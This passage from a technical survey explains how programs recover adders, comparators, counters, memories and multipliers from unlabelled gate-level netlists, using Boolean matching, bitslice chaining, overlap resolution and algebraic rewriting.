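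Yin and colleagues need exact matches because the verification tool they use can only simplify exact full adders. An analyst who wants to know where a chip does arithmetic would learn more from the 10,942.

With larger cuts, the loose rule also treats adders and comparators as the same component. Thornton (2026), in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions*, compares the test A > B, for two-bit numbers A and B, with the carry out of a two-bit adder. Their truth tables differ in eight of the sixteen rows. But inverting both bits of B, as c2670 does to compare numbers with an adder, turns one function into the other, so the two are NPN-equivalent.

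It seems best to search with the loose rule and record the transformation behind each match, which the program already works out when it computes the canonical form. A borrow would be recorded as "majority with input a inverted", which distinguishes it from a carry. A single column still isn't enough to identify the component, because the inverted input could be one of a subtractor's data wires or an adder's incoming carry. The program has to check which input comes from the neighbouring column.

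### When the surrounding logic changes the function

So far the subcircuit has computed the whole library function, but synthesis tools often simplify a component to suit its surroundings.

The simplest cause is a constant input. If b is always 0, majority(a, b, c) reduces to a AND c, and if b is always 1, it reduces to a OR c. A 32-bit adder that always adds the same number may therefore contain no majority functions, only a chain of AND and OR gates for the carries and XOR or XNOR gates for the sums. Adding the reduced functions to the library is easy but helps little, because AND and OR match gates everywhere in a netlist. A matcher has to recognize the adder by how its gates connect.

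Two correct versions of a component can also differ on input combinations that never occur. Engineers call these don't-cares, because the circuit's output for them has no effect. A four-bit register that holds a decimal digit never contains the values 10 to 15, so the tool may choose any output for those six rows of the truth table. This gives 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 correct tables for each function that reads the register, and a program that compares complete tables would accept only one of them.

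Sometimes a different cut avoids the problem. When a tool swaps the full adder's final OR gate for an XOR gate, the cut {a, b, c} still gives the same function, because the logic between those inputs and the final gate never produces the combination on which OR and XOR differ. But the decimal digit's restriction comes from how the register behaves over time, and since cuts stop at flip-flops, no cut can remove it.

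A program could instead ignore the truth-table rows that never occur, but then matching no longer sorts functions into classes. OR and XOR differ only when both inputs are 1. If that never happens, a gate can match both of them, although they don't match each other. The gate then has no single canonical form to look up, so the program has to compare it with library entries one by one. The program must also analyse the logic that feeds the cut to find out which input combinations can occur.

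Thornton speeds up these comparisons by searching over input orders only. For each order, the method computes a Walsh transform, which measures how closely a function agrees with each possible XOR of its inputs. Inverting inputs changes only the signs of the results, so one transform covers all the inversions. Thornton reports exact answers at eight inputs up to a hundred times faster than by ordinary search.

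### Learning to recognise a function

A tool may also restructure a circuit so that no part of it computes the library function any more. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Matching of Logic Subgraphs*, give the example of a × (b + c), which contains an adder for b + c. The equivalent circuit a × b + a × c has no adder for b + c, since its only adder adds the two products. They still want a search for b + c to succeed in the second circuit, so they count a function as present if some equivalent version of the whole circuit contains it.

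Taken literally, this definition is too broad. The function a AND b equals (a OR b) XOR (a XOR b), so an OR gate would count as present in an AND gate. Zheng and colleagues assume that circuits have no removable parts, but that doesn't exclude this example, because all three gates in the expression are necessary.

In practice, they define a match by how they construct the data. They cut small single-output circuits out of three benchmark collections and take a random piece of each as the query. They then use ABC to restructure the circuit, check that its wiring has changed, and convert it into factory cells. The query and the restructured circuit form a positive pair, while a negative pair consists of the query and a circuit from another pair.

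One neural network handles circuits of AND gates and inverters, and another handles circuits of factory cells. Each converts a circuit into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small classifier takes the embeddings of the query and the candidate and predicts whether the candidate contains the query. Training also moves the embeddings of equivalent circuits closer together. A second stage marks which cells of the candidate correspond to the query.

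Zheng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.8% for the classifier, with 94.5% on restructured circuits and 93.1% on circuits of factory cells. Earlier neural methods, most of which compare structure, scored close to 50%, no better than guessing. In the second stage, the overlap between the marked cells and the correct ones had a Dice score of 91.3%, where 100% is a perfect match. Marking every cell would have scored about 60%, because the query made up roughly two fifths of the circuit on average.

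This task is much easier than finding a five-gate adder among 14,000 gates. The negative pairs are also easy to tell apart, since a random piece of another circuit probably looks quite different. The results therefore don't show whether the model can distinguish a carry from a borrow, which an exact test does by comparing eight bits.

Even the small error rates in this experiment would produce many false matches in a library search, where most candidates match nothing. On factory cells, the model recognised 92.6% of the true pairs and wrongly accepted about 6.4% of the false ones. At those rates, a search through 10,000 candidates with 100 real copies would find about 93 of the copies and raise about 630 false alarms.

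An exact match, unlike the learned score, also shows which wire corresponds to which input of the library function. An analyst needs those correspondences to join one-bit matches into a larger component. If the model identifies a region that computes the function, an exact test can confirm the match and identify the corresponding wires. This isn't possible for a function like b + c in a × b + a × c, because no region of the circuit computes it.

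*BoolE* recovers some hidden functions while keeping the match exact. It applies rules of logic to generate many equivalent forms of the netlist, then looks for majority and XOR functions with the same three inputs. In the optimised 128-bit multiplier, it recovered 16,001 of the 16,128 full adders, while the ordinary exact search found none. It is slower than looking up cuts, and took 50 minutes on the 128-bit multiplier made of factory cells. It also finds only full adders, using recognition rules that Yin and colleagues collected from multipliers, so a broader library would need more rules.

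## How do one-bit matches become adders, multiplexers and comparators?

After Boolean matching, the program has a list of gates, each with a cut and the library function it computes on that cut. A 32-bit adder contributes 64 separate entries, a sum and a carry for each column. The program combines these into one component using the connections between the matched bitslices. Subramanyan and colleagues use two rules. One groups slices that share an input wire, and the other chains slices when the output of one is an input of the next.

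### Slices that share a wire

A multiplexer that chooses between two 8-bit numbers consists of eight copies of the function sa + s'b, where s' means NOT s. Each copy has its own data wires a and b, but all eight share the select wire s. The function treats its three inputs differently, so each match records which wire is a, which is b and which is s. The program collects all the matches and groups them by select wire.

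The slices of one multiplexer don't always read the same wire. A signal that drives many gates often passes through buffers, which repeat it at greater strength, so different slices may read different copies of s. Subramanyan and colleagues run a simple structural check to find wires that always carry the same value, and treat those wires as one.

The same rule finds decoders, which take a binary number and turn on the one output wire that corresponds to it. All the slices of a decoder read the same number. The rule also works for functions that aren't in the library. If forty slices compute the same unknown function and share a wire, they are probably one component, and the program can pass the unlabeled group to an analyst.

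Slices that share a wire don't always belong to the same component, though. The program makes each group as large as it can, so if one signal switches both a 32-bit multiplexer and an unrelated 8-bit one, the program combines them into a single 40-bit multiplexer. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (Narayanan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. It describes a method for FPGAs that groups flip-flops into registers by their shared control signals. In one encryption core, all 3,968 flip-flops had the same control signal, and the method found no registers.

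### A four-bit adder from eight matches

The second rule, chaining, is what assembles an adder. Suppose the program has found these eight matches in a netlist:

```
majority (carry)              three-input XOR (sum)
n31 on {n04, n17, n22}        n35 on {n09, n12, n31}
n40 on {n02, n25, n58}        n49 on {n11, n19, n40}
n58 on {n09, n12, n31}        n70 on {n04, n17, n22}
n63 on {n11, n19, n40}        n81 on {n02, n25, n58}
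```

The program starts with the majority matches and looks for outputs that appear in another match's cut. The wire n31 is in the cut of n58, n58 is in the cut of n40, and n40 is in the cut of n63. This gives the chain n31, n58, n40, n63. The program then pairs each carry with the XOR match on the same cut, and removes the incoming carry from the cut to find the data wires:

| Column | Data wires | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
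|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | two of n04, n17, n22 | the third | n70 | n31 |
| 1 | n09, n12 | n31 | n35 | n58 |
| 2 | n02, n25 | n58 | n81 | n40 |
| 3 | n11, n19 | n40 | n49 | n63 |

The eight entries now form one four-bit adder, whose sum bits from highest to lowest are n49, n81, n35 and n70. The carry chain determines this order, because a carry always moves from a lower bit position to a higher one.

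The chain doesn't show which data wire belongs to which of the two numbers. The wires n09 and n12 could be a and b or b and a, and any of the three wires in column 0 could be the carry in. That leaves 24 possible readings, counting two readings as one if they only swap the names of the two numbers. The sum is the same in all of them, so no test of the adder's function can decide between them, and the program needs information from outside the adder. If n09, n02 and n11 all come from one register, they are probably bits of the same number. Narayanan and colleagues suggest grouping flip-flops for this purpose.

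Many adders have no carry input. Column 0 is then a half adder, whose carry is only an AND gate, and the majority chain starts at column 1. A program that looked only at the majority chain would report a four-bit adder as a three-bit adder with an unusual carry input. It should also check whether the first carry wire is the AND of two wires whose XOR exists nearby.

Chaining also finds parity trees, in which XOR slices feed other XOR slices to test whether an odd number of many wires are 1. The same pattern can occur when one adder feeds another. In a circuit for a + b + d, each sum bit of the first adder is an input to an XOR slice of the second, so the program can report a parity tree in every column. These reports would be correct, because the final sum bit is the XOR of five wires, but they wouldn't help an analyst.

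FPGAs make chaining much easier because they contain ready-made carry blocks. In the Xilinx chips that Narayanan and colleagues studied, each block handles four columns and has numbered pins. Their program follows the carry wire from block to block and reads the bit order from the pin numbers. It then compares the logic in front of the pins with a library. For an adder, one pin in each column receives a XOR b and another receives either a or b, since the block uses that pin only when a and b are equal.

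Some of these chains add or subtract depending on a side input, a wire that selects the operation. To find it, the program looks for a wire that reaches the XOR pin in every column. It sets that wire to 0 and then to 1, and compares the remaining logic with the library each time.

### Comparators

An equality comparator outputs 1 when two numbers are the same. It uses one XNOR gate per pair of bits, which outputs 1 when the two bits are equal, and an AND of all the results:

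equal = (a<sub>0</sub> XNOR b<sub>0</sub>) · (a<sub>1</sub> XNOR b<sub>1</sub>) · (a<sub>2</sub> XNOR b<sub>2</sub>) · (a<sub>3</sub> XNOR b<sub>3</sub>)

The XNOR slices share no inputs, and none feeds another. Their outputs meet in the same AND gate or tree of AND gates, so the program has to search forward from the slices to find the connection. A synthesis tool may instead use XOR gates followed by a NOR, which tests that no pair of bits differs, so the search has to accept either form. The search can't recover the bit order, because an equality test gives the same result in any order.

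*High-Level Model of c2670* describes an equality checker that compares two 17-bit numbers. The checker has 34 input wires, far more than a six-input cut can hold, but each one-bit slice has only two. If one of the numbers is fixed, the circuit no longer contains these slices. For example, a test for whether a four-bit number equals 5 is a single AND with two of its inputs inverted, and one output of a decoder has the same structure.

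A magnitude comparator, which tests whether A is less than B, is harder to recognise. One way to build it is to subtract B from A and see whether the top column has to borrow. In each column the borrow is majority(NOT a, b, c), where c is the borrow from the column below. For A = 5 (0101) and B = 6 (0110):

| Column | a | b | Borrow in | Borrow out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
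| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final borrow is 1, so A is less than B. The difference bits are unused, so the synthesis tool deletes the XOR gates that would have computed them, leaving only the borrow chain. Unlike the carry chain in an adder, this chain distinguishes A from B, because the inverted data input belongs to A in every column.

Such a comparator is easy to mislabel. A program that ignores inversions reports an adder, as it would for a subtractor. A stricter program finds a chain of borrows and reports a subtractor, which describes the gates fairly but not their purpose. The main sign of a comparator is the absence of XOR slices, but this is weak evidence because the tool could have merged a real subtractor's XOR gates into later logic, where the matcher can't find them. Some circuits are also both, since a processor can compare two numbers with the same subtractor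 it uses for arithmetic.

The adder-based comparators in the benchmark circuits c7552 and c2670 also have functions that the label "adder" would leave out. The ISCAS High-Level Models page on c7552 describes a second comparison output, for a 17-bit portion of the inputs. In c2670, the comparator contains two identical adders with identical inputs, and an extra output shows whether they agree. A disagreement would reveal a manufacturing fault in one of them.

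On synthesised designs, the program may not find a chain to label. Subramanyan and colleagues note that less-than and greater-than circuits contain repeated slices, but the slices don't connect in a clean pattern, so they leave these circuits to a human analyst. A likely reason is that a comparator needs only the final borrow, so the synthesis tool can combine the columns in a tree, which is faster than a chain. Their results list equality comparators but have no category for magnitude comparators. Any in their test designs must therefore be unlabelled or counted as something else, perhaps subtractors.

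The FPGA carry blocks help again here, because the chain survives synthesis. Narayanan and colleagues tell comparators from adders and subtractors by checking which output pins the rest of the circuit uses, since a comparison produces one bit and an addition or subtraction produces a whole word. In ten designs with 357 carry chains, they identified 108 adders, 22 subtractors, 41 circuits that can do either, three arithmetic logic units and six comparators. They couldn't identify the other 177 chains, so the number of comparators may be low partly because their library missed some.

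### From bits to words

Once the program has assembled an adder, it can identify n49, n81, n35 and n70 as wires that together carry one four-bit number. Such a group of wires is called a word. Subramanyan and colleagues record the inputs and outputs of every assembled module as words, then use them to find other words that slice matching didn't find.

They do this by following a word through the gates it feeds. For example, suppose the program already knows the three-bit word u, and the netlist contains these gates for each bit i:

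```
x_i = u_i AND (NOT c)
y_i = v_i AND c
w_i = x_i NOR y_i
```

The program takes the gates that read u and groups their outputs by gate type and by the input pin that u enters. This makes x a candidate word. To test x, the program looks for control wires, meaning wires a few gates back from every bit of the candidate, and it finds c.

It then simulates the gates with five possible values instead of two: 0, 1, D, D' and X. D stands for the unknown value of a bit in the starting word, D' for its inverse, and X for any other unknown value. An AND gate with inputs D and 1 outputs D, and one with inputs X and 0 outputs 0. The test succeeds if every wire in the candidate has the value D or D'. When c is 0, x<sub>i</sub> is D AND 1, which is D, so x is a word.

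The program continues from x to w. With c still at 0, y<sub>i</sub> is X AND 0, which is 0, so w<sub>i</sub> is D NOR 0, which is D'. This makes the word w the inverse of u when c is 0. When c is 1, x<sub>i</sub> is 0 and y<sub>i</sub> is X, so w<sub>i</sub> is X and the test fails. The program then works backwards from w and finds that w is the inverse of v when c is 1. This step lets it find v, which might have no other connection to a known component.

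Trying every setting of the control wires would take too long, so the program sets only three at a time and leaves the rest at X. With 20 control wires, this takes 9,120 simulations instead of more than a million. But the program misses any path that opens only when four control wires have particular values.

Propagation can also carry bit order from one component to another. The slices of a multiplexer or register are independent, so nothing inside the component shows which bit is highest. Adders and subtractors supply words with a known order, and Subramanyan and colleagues could sometimes follow one of these words to a register to order the register's bits. Their earlier account used a simpler method based on matching gate structure. There, they started with 758 words in the floating-point unit, and propagation added 2,461 more.

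Other researchers find words without starting from a matched component. Karadağ and colleagues list several clues these researchers use, such as flip-flops that sit close together on the chip, or that receive data from the same registers and send it to the same registers. They also describe ways to recover the order of an arithmetic circuit's inputs. In an adder, the lowest input bits can affect every column of the sum, while the highest can affect only the top column and the carry out.

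### Modules that overlap

These searches run independently, so they often put the same gate in several modules. For example, a memory contains multiplexers that choose which stored word to read, and the program reports both. It also joins neighbouring small multiplexers into larger ones but keeps the small ones on the list. For some of the larger designs, Subramanyan and colleagues ended up with tens of thousands of modules, too many to sort through by hand.

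Their earlier program deleted a module if it lay entirely inside another, and left partial overlaps to the analyst. The later one treats the choice as an integer linear program, a problem in which a solver picks whole-number values that make a total as large or small as possible while obeying a set of linear constraints. Each module i has a variable x<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 if the program keeps the module and 0 if it drops it. If a gate lies in modules 3, 8 and 20, the constraint

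x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>8</sub> + x<sub>20</sub> ≤ 1

allows the program to keep at most one of them. There is one such constraint for every gate that lies in more than one module.

The solver can maximise Σ S<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, the number of labelled gates, where S<sub>i</sub> is the number of gates in module i. Or it can minimise Σ x<sub>i</sub>, the number of modules, while requiring that Σ S<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> reach a chosen target. The second objective is meant to produce a description that is easier to read. Suppose the same five gates can be labelled either as a full adder or as two half adders and an OR gate. Both descriptions score equally under the first objective because they label the same number of gates. The full adder scores better under the second because it is one module instead of three.

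Keeping or dropping whole modules can discard good matches. Subramanyan and colleagues describe a five-bit multiplexer with two slices that also belong to a memory. Suppose each slice has three gates, all five slices share one inverter, and the memory has 200 gates, including the six in the two shared slices. The solver can keep only one module, so it keeps the memory's 200 gates over the multiplexer's 16, and the ten multiplexer gates outside the memory lose their label.

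A better answer is to keep the memory and the three slices that don't overlap it. To allow this, the program gives each slice its own variable, m<sub>1</sub> to m<sub>5</sub>, and adds m<sub>0</sub> for the multiplexer as a whole, which also covers the inverter. With r for the memory, the problem becomes:

```
maximise    m0 + 3(m1 + m2 + m3 + m4 + m5) + 200r
subject to  m4 + r ≤ 1
            m5 + r ≤ 1
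            m0 ≥ mj                        for each slice j
            m1 + m2 + m3 + m4 + m5 ≥ 2·m0
```

The third constraint keeps the shared inverter whenever any slice is kept. The last one rules out a multiplexer with only one slice. The best solution keeps m<sub>0</sub>, m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>2</sub>, m<sub>3</sub> and r, and labels 210 gates. Modules such as counters and memories don't divide into independent slices, so each still has a single variable.

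On the floating-point unit, allowing slices raised the share of labelled gates by four percentage points, but it also raised the number of modules from 333 to 497. The overlap step as a whole removed most of what the searches had reported:

| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adders or subtractors | 130 | 37 |
| Decoders | 843 | 59 |
| Multiplexers | 2,887 | 140 |
| Equality comparators | 24 | 13 |
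| Parity trees, all-zero and all-one detectors | 1,272 | 36 |

Ten of the last 36 are parity trees. Subramanyan and colleagues had reported 129 adders or subtractors and 102 parity trees in the same design when they used the simpler rule of their earlier program. These figures depend heavily on how the program handles overlaps, so 37 isn't a reliable count of the plus and minus signs in the source code.

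Real circuits also don't always follow the limit of one module per gate. If an arithmetic unit uses the same AND gate for addition and for bitwise AND, the gate belongs to two components, and the program has to leave it out of one. The overlap step might also discard a module that would help an analyst expose a Trojan, so Subramanyan and colleagues listed the modules from before and after that step for the two test designs in which they had planted Trojans.

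## How are components matched that are too large or too variable for a truth table?

A truth table for an adder of two 32-bit numbers would need 2<sup>64</sup> rows. Other components have no single truth table. A processor's arithmetic unit computes a different function for each instruction, and a counter's next state depends on the start and reset logic its designer chose. For components like these, the library instead holds a description such as a reference circuit, a formula with blanks, or an equation between numbers.

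### Arithmetic units and side inputs

Subramanyan and colleagues look for larger components between the words their program has already found. Given two words that might be inputs and one that might be the output, the program extracts the largest piece of combinational logic that connects them. This piece usually also has side inputs from other wires, which may select the operation it performs.

A four-bit adder-subtractor has just one side input, the mode wire m. Each column inverts b when m is 1, and m is also the carry into the lowest column:

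```
s_i     = a_i XOR (b_i XOR m) XOR c_i
c_(i+1) = majority(a_i, b_i XOR m, c_i)
c_0     = m
```

When m is 0, the circuit computes a + b. When m is 1, inverting b gives 15 − b and the extra carry adds 1, so the total is a − b + 16. Four output bits can't represent 16, so they hold a − b, with negative results wrapping around so that −1 becomes 15, −2 becomes 14, and so on.

This circuit equals neither an adder nor a subtractor, because its output depends on m. The program therefore asks whether some fixed setting of the side inputs makes the candidate C equal to a reference circuit R for all data:

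∃Y ∀X: C(X, Y) = R(X)

Here X stands for the data wires and Y for the side inputs. The program builds the formula by feeding the same data to both circuits and comparing their outputs, an arrangement called a miter. It then passes the formula to a solver for quantified Boolean formulas, which contain "there exists" and "for all".

Suppose R is a subtractor. A solver might try m = 0 first and find that a = 0 and b = 1 rule it out, since the circuit outputs 1 and the subtractor outputs 15. It then tries m = 1 and finds no data on which the two circuits differ, so the circuit matches a subtractor when m is 1. If R is bitwise AND, the same data rule out both settings, because AND gives 0 while the circuit gives 1 or 15. With one side input, a program could try both values, but with many side inputs there are too many settings to try.

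The order of "there exists" and "for all" matters. If the solver could choose a different m for each input, the adder-subtractor would also match a circuit that adds when a is even and subtracts when a is odd.

Subramanyan and colleagues used this method to identify the 8-bit arithmetic logic unit (ALU) in the oc8051, an open-source version of the 8051 microcontroller. The ALU adds, subtracts, rotates or negates depending on how its side inputs are set. Searching for repeated bitslices could not have found it, because each operation appears only under its own setting.

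To do this, Subramanyan and colleagues needed to know something about the design in advance. The library must have a reference circuit for each operation, with the right number of operands and the right width, and these details vary between processors. The researchers took them from the 8051's instruction set, but an analyst recovering an undocumented chip would have to guess them. The researchers consider a fully general ALU detector hard to write, and leave a large library of such components to future work.

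A match shows that the circuit can perform an operation, but not that it ever does, because the solver may choose a setting of the side inputs that the rest of the chip never produces. The test can also accept a wrong match if the program mistakes a data word for side inputs. For example, a circuit for a + b + d matches an ordinary adder when the solver sets d to 0. To rule out such cases, an analyst has to trace the side inputs back to the logic that drives them.

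The formula also requires the order of the bits in each word to be known in advance. *Template-Based Circuit Understanding* (Gascón et al., 2014) removes this requirement. Signatures first rule out many of the possible pairings between the two circuits' wires, and a solver then searches for the correct pairing and the control setting together. Some pruning is essential because sixteen input wires can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways.

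In *Reverse Engineering Circuits Using Behavioral Pattern Mining*, Li, Wasson and Seshia (2012) instead match patterns in an unknown subcircuit's behaviour with those of abstract library components. Subramanyan and colleagues point out that this method needs another program to supply the subcircuits.

### Counters

When a binary counter counts up, bit i changes only if all the lower bits are 1, as when 0111 becomes 1000. The input to the flip-flop for bit i therefore depends on bit i and every lower bit, but on no higher bit. Subramanyan and colleagues build a graph with a node for each flip-flop and an edge wherever a path through gates leads from a flip-flop's output to its own input or another's. They then search the graph for ordered sets of flip-flops in which v<sub>i</sub> has an edge to v<sub>j</sub> exactly when i ≤ j.

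Other circuits have this wiring too. An accumulator, which adds a new number to a running total at each tick, also has lower bits that feed higher ones. The program therefore has to check the functions as well. Writing L<sub>i</sub> for the AND of all the bits below bit i, with L<sub>1</sub> = 1, the next value of bit i in a counter is

next<sub>i</sub> = r'e·L<sub>i</sub>·q<sub>i</sub>' + r'e·L<sub>i</sub>'·q<sub>i</sub> + r'e'·q<sub>i</sub> + s

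In this formula, q<sub>i</sub> is the current value of the bit, r resets the counter, e enables counting and s forces the bit to 1. The first term turns a 0 into a 1 when all the lower bits are 1. The next two terms keep a 1 unchanged when some lower bit is 0 or when counting is disabled.

The formula doesn't specify r, e and s, which can be any functions of other wires as long as they are the same for every bit. The library entry is therefore a family of functions, and a program can't look up a member of it by canonical form.

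To test for the family without knowing r, e and s, the program takes the actual function at the input of each flip-flop and fixes the counter bits in three ways. Each resulting function is a cofactor. If the circuit is a counter, the cofactors are:

| Lower bits | Bit i | Next value of bit i |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0 | f<sub>i</sub> = r'e + s |
| All 1 | 1 | g<sub>i</sub> = r'e' + s |
| Not all 1 | 1 | h<sub>i</sub> = r' + s |

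The right-hand sides don't depend on i, so all the f's must be equal, as must all the g's and all the h's, although an f need not equal a g. The program checks each equality by using a SAT solver to search for inputs on which the two functions differ. A SAT solver looks for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that there are none.

A three-bit counter with an enable wire e, a reset wire r and no set input has these next-state functions:

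```
d1 = r' AND (q1 XOR e)
d2 = r' AND (q2 XOR (e AND q1))
d3 = r' AND (q3 XOR (e AND q1 AND q2))
```

To find f<sub>3</sub>, the program sets q1 and q2 to 1 and q3 to 0 in d3, which leaves r'e. The other cofactors follow in the same way:

| | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | r'e | r'e' | (no lower bits) |
| Bit 2 | r'e | r'e' | r' |
| Bit 3 | r'e | r'e' | r' |

Each column agrees, so the circuit passes. If bit 3 had its own reset wire t, f<sub>3</sub> would be t'e, and the solver would find a difference at r = 1, t = 0 and e = 1. The accumulator also fails because, if x is the number it adds, f is x<sub>1</sub> for bit 1 but x<sub>1</sub> XOR x<sub>2</sub> for bit 2.

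Some real counters also fail the test. A processor's program counter counts up, but it loads a new address when the program jumps. Loading puts a different data wire into the function of each bit, so the f's no longer match. A counter that runs from 0 to 9 fails earlier, at the wiring stage, because its top bit feeds a lower one to bring the count back to 0.

The published test can also accept a circuit that doesn't count, because it omits the case in which bit i is 0 and the lower bits aren't all 1. Suppose the next value of q1 is NOT q1 and the next value of q2 is q1 NAND q2. These two flip-flops have the right wiring and pass every comparison, but starting from 00 they go to 11 and then back to 00. In the omitted case, the next value should equal s, which equals f AND g. Checking this would reject the pair, since f AND g is 0 and the actual next value is 1. Subramanyan and colleagues claim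 only that unequal cofactors rule a counter out.

The counter search found five counters in the oc8051. It was the slowest part of the analysis, and on a system-on-chip with more than 375,000 combinational elements it timed out even after the researchers had simplified the netlist. They had to divide the chip into its separate cores before running the search.

### Shift registers and memories

A shift register moves every bit one place along at each tick. Its formula has the same blanks as the counter's:

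next<sub>i</sub> = r'(e·q<sub>i−1</sub> + e'·q<sub>i</sub>) + s

To find shift registers, the program looks for chains of flip-flops with exactly one path from each to the next. It then compares two cofactors of each bit's next-state function across the chain. If e, r and s are the enable, reset and set functions, the next value of bit i should be r'e + s when the previous bit is 1 and bit i is 0, and r'e' + s when the previous bit is 0 and bit i is 1. Subramanyan and colleagues found seven shift registers in their floating-point unit. If several chains have the same length and the same e, r and s, the program combines them into one register that shifts whole words.

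For a memory, the library entry is a list of properties. To recognise the logic that reads a stored bit, the program checks that every setting of the address wires passes exactly one stored bit to the output, possibly inverted, and that every stored bit has an address. To recognise the writing logic, it checks that each word's write signal can be 1 and that no two write signals can be 1 at once. These properties don't specify a size, so the same entry fits memories of any size. The entry matched a register file of 32 words with 32 bits each in the floating-point unit.

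The program checks the memory properties with binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a graph that represents a function as a sequence of tests on one input at a time, in a fixed order. Branches that lead to the same remaining function are merged, which makes the graph far smaller than the truth table for many circuits.

### Why multipliers are harder

A decision diagram stays small if the inputs already tested can affect the rest of the result in only a few ways. For an adder, the diagram can test the two numbers column by column, and after each column only the carry affects the higher bits. A multiplier multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, so the bits already tested can affect the rest of the result in many ways. If the diagram tests all the bits of one 16-bit number first, it may have to represent up to 65,536 functions of the other number.

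*Arisca* (Li, Li and Xu, 2026) notes that equivalence checks based on decision diagrams often run out of memory on multipliers. It cites a 1991 paper in which Randal Bryant proved that the diagram for a multiplier grows exponentially with the multiplier's width, whatever order the inputs are read in. *PolyCleaner* (2018) reports that the running time of SAT solvers on multipliers also grows exponentially with the number of bits.

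Multipliers also vary more in structure than most components. They all work roughly like long multiplication on paper. The first stage generates rows called partial products, the second reduces them to two rows, and the third adds those two. But each stage has several common designs:

- An array multiplier, such as the benchmark c6288, adds the rows one after another in a regular grid.
- A Wallace tree adds them in groups of three, with many full adders working at the same time. The tree takes fewer steps than an array, but its wiring is irregular.
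- Booth encoding changes the rows themselves. It reads one number several bits at a time and uses multiples of the other number, some of them negative. This produces fewer rows, but they are no longer simple ANDs of one bit from each number.

A Booth multiplier can add its rows with either an array or a tree. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) lists two ways to generate the rows, five ways to reduce them and nine final adders, which makes 90 combinations before any optimisation.

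A library could hold all 90, but most of these designs have smaller parts in common. Mahzoon, Große and Drechsler (2019) found in *RevSCA* that half adders, full adders and larger blocks of the same kind made up about 70% of the logic in their 64-bit multipliers, on average. Their 64-bit Booth multipliers had about 2,400 to 2,700 of these blocks, and the others had about 4,000 to 4,400.

### From half adders to a product

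For a half adder with inputs x and y,

2 × carry + sum = x + y

For a full adder, the right-hand side is x + y + z. These equations hold whichever gates the circuit uses. Once a program has found the adders, it can use the equations to work out what the whole circuit computes.

A multiplier for two 2-bit numbers needs four AND gates and two half adders:

```
a0 AND b0                             --> z0
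a0 AND b1, a1 AND b0 --> half adder 1 --> sum z1, carry c
a1 AND b1, c         --> half adder 2 --> sum z2, carry z3
```

The program starts with the value of the output word and works backwards, replacing the outputs of each block with its inputs:

```
  z0 + 2·z1 + 4·z2 + 8·z3
= z0 + 2·z1 + 4·(z2 + 2·z3)
= z0 + 2·z1 + 4·(a1·b1 + c)                 by half adder 2
= z0 + 2·(z1 + 2·c) + 4·a1·b1
= z0 + 2·(a0·b1 + a1·b0) + 4·a1·b1          by half adder 1
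= a0·b0 + 2·a0·b1 + 2·a1·b0 + 4·a1·b1
= (a0 + 2·a1) · (b0 + 2·b1)
```

The last line is the product of the two input numbers. This procedure, called backward rewriting, here replaces a sixteen-row truth table with a few lines of algebra, and the reduction grows quickly with the width of the input numbers.

The program can also do this gate by gate, because each gate has its own polynomial. When the variables can only be 0 or 1, x AND y equals xy, NOT x equals 1 − x, and x XOR y equals x + y − 2xy. If half adder 2 had an OR gate, x + y − xy, in place of its XOR gate, the rewriting would leave an extra term, 4·a0·a1·b0·b1, which is nonzero only when all four input bits are 1. The faulty circuit would therefore compute 3 × 3 as 13 and get every other product right.

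Most of this work comes from hardware verification, where engineers already know what the circuit should compute. They subtract the expected formula from the output polynomial and check that the result is zero. An analyst with an unlabelled netlist doesn't have that formula, but rewriting can produce one. In *Rewriting Environment for Arithmetic Circuit Verification*, Yu, Yasin and colleagues derive the input expression from the circuit itself.

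The resulting polynomial also shows which input wires belong together. If the four inputs had been unlabelled wires, the program would have ended with something like

n1·n3 + 2·n1·n4 + 2·n2·n3 + 4·n2·n4 = (n1 + 2·n2) · (n3 + 2·n4)

An analyst could tell from the factors that n1 and n2 form one number, with n1 as the lower bit, and that n3 and n4 form the other. The program does need the order of the output bits, because it uses their weights (1, 2, 4 and 8) to write the first line.

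### Terms that cancel too late

On large multipliers, the intermediate polynomials can grow until the program runs out of memory, even though the final answer is short. A major cause is that a half adder's sum and carry are never both 1, so their product is always 0. The algebra confirms this. Since x² = x when x is 0 or 1,

(x + y − 2xy) · xy = xy + xy − 2xy = 0

If a program has already multiplied such a product by other terms and expanded the result, it may have to carry many useless terms, called vanishing monomials, for a long time before they cancel. Mahzoon, Grosse and Drechsler (2022) proved in *RevSCA-2.0* that these terms originate where both outputs of a half adder lead into the same gate. This happens in fast final adders, which combine signals from many columns to avoid waiting for a carry. *Avoiding Big Integers* (2026) reports that one rewriting tool failed on 19 multipliers,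 14 of which ended in a carry look-ahead adder, a common fast design.

To solve this problem, the 2019 program first finds the half adders by matching cuts, allowing for inverted inputs and outputs. It then deletes the vanishing terms from small regions of the circuit before rewriting the whole circuit.

Earlier programs recognised a half adder only as an AND gate next to an XOR gate. Mahzoon and colleagues showed that this method was fragile by rebuilding the adders in 16-bit multipliers with a different set of gates. Most of the AND-XOR pairs disappeared, and one array multiplier had none left.

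Some multipliers also use a block called a compressor, which adds five bits and has three outputs:

2 × carry<sub>1</sub> + 2 × carry<sub>2</sub> + sum = x + y + z + w + v

A five-input compressor has a short truth table, but many different tables are correct. When two or three of the inputs are 1, exactly one of the two carry outputs must be 1, and it can be either one. This happens in 20 of the 32 rows, so there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, correct tables even before counting inversions. Mahzoon and colleagues store them as a single entry. In those 20 rows, the entry requires only that the two carries differ.

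The program verified 64-bit multipliers of eight designs in 31 to 162 seconds. The largest circuits multiplied two 512-bit numbers and had more than two million gates each. Verifying them took between about two and six days, and in one of them the program removed more than 38 million vanishing terms. Finding the adders took 12% of the running time on average, while rewriting the whole circuit took 73%. A commercial verification tool tested for comparison finished only the 16-bit multipliers within the 150-hour limit.

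### Restoring adders with e-graphs

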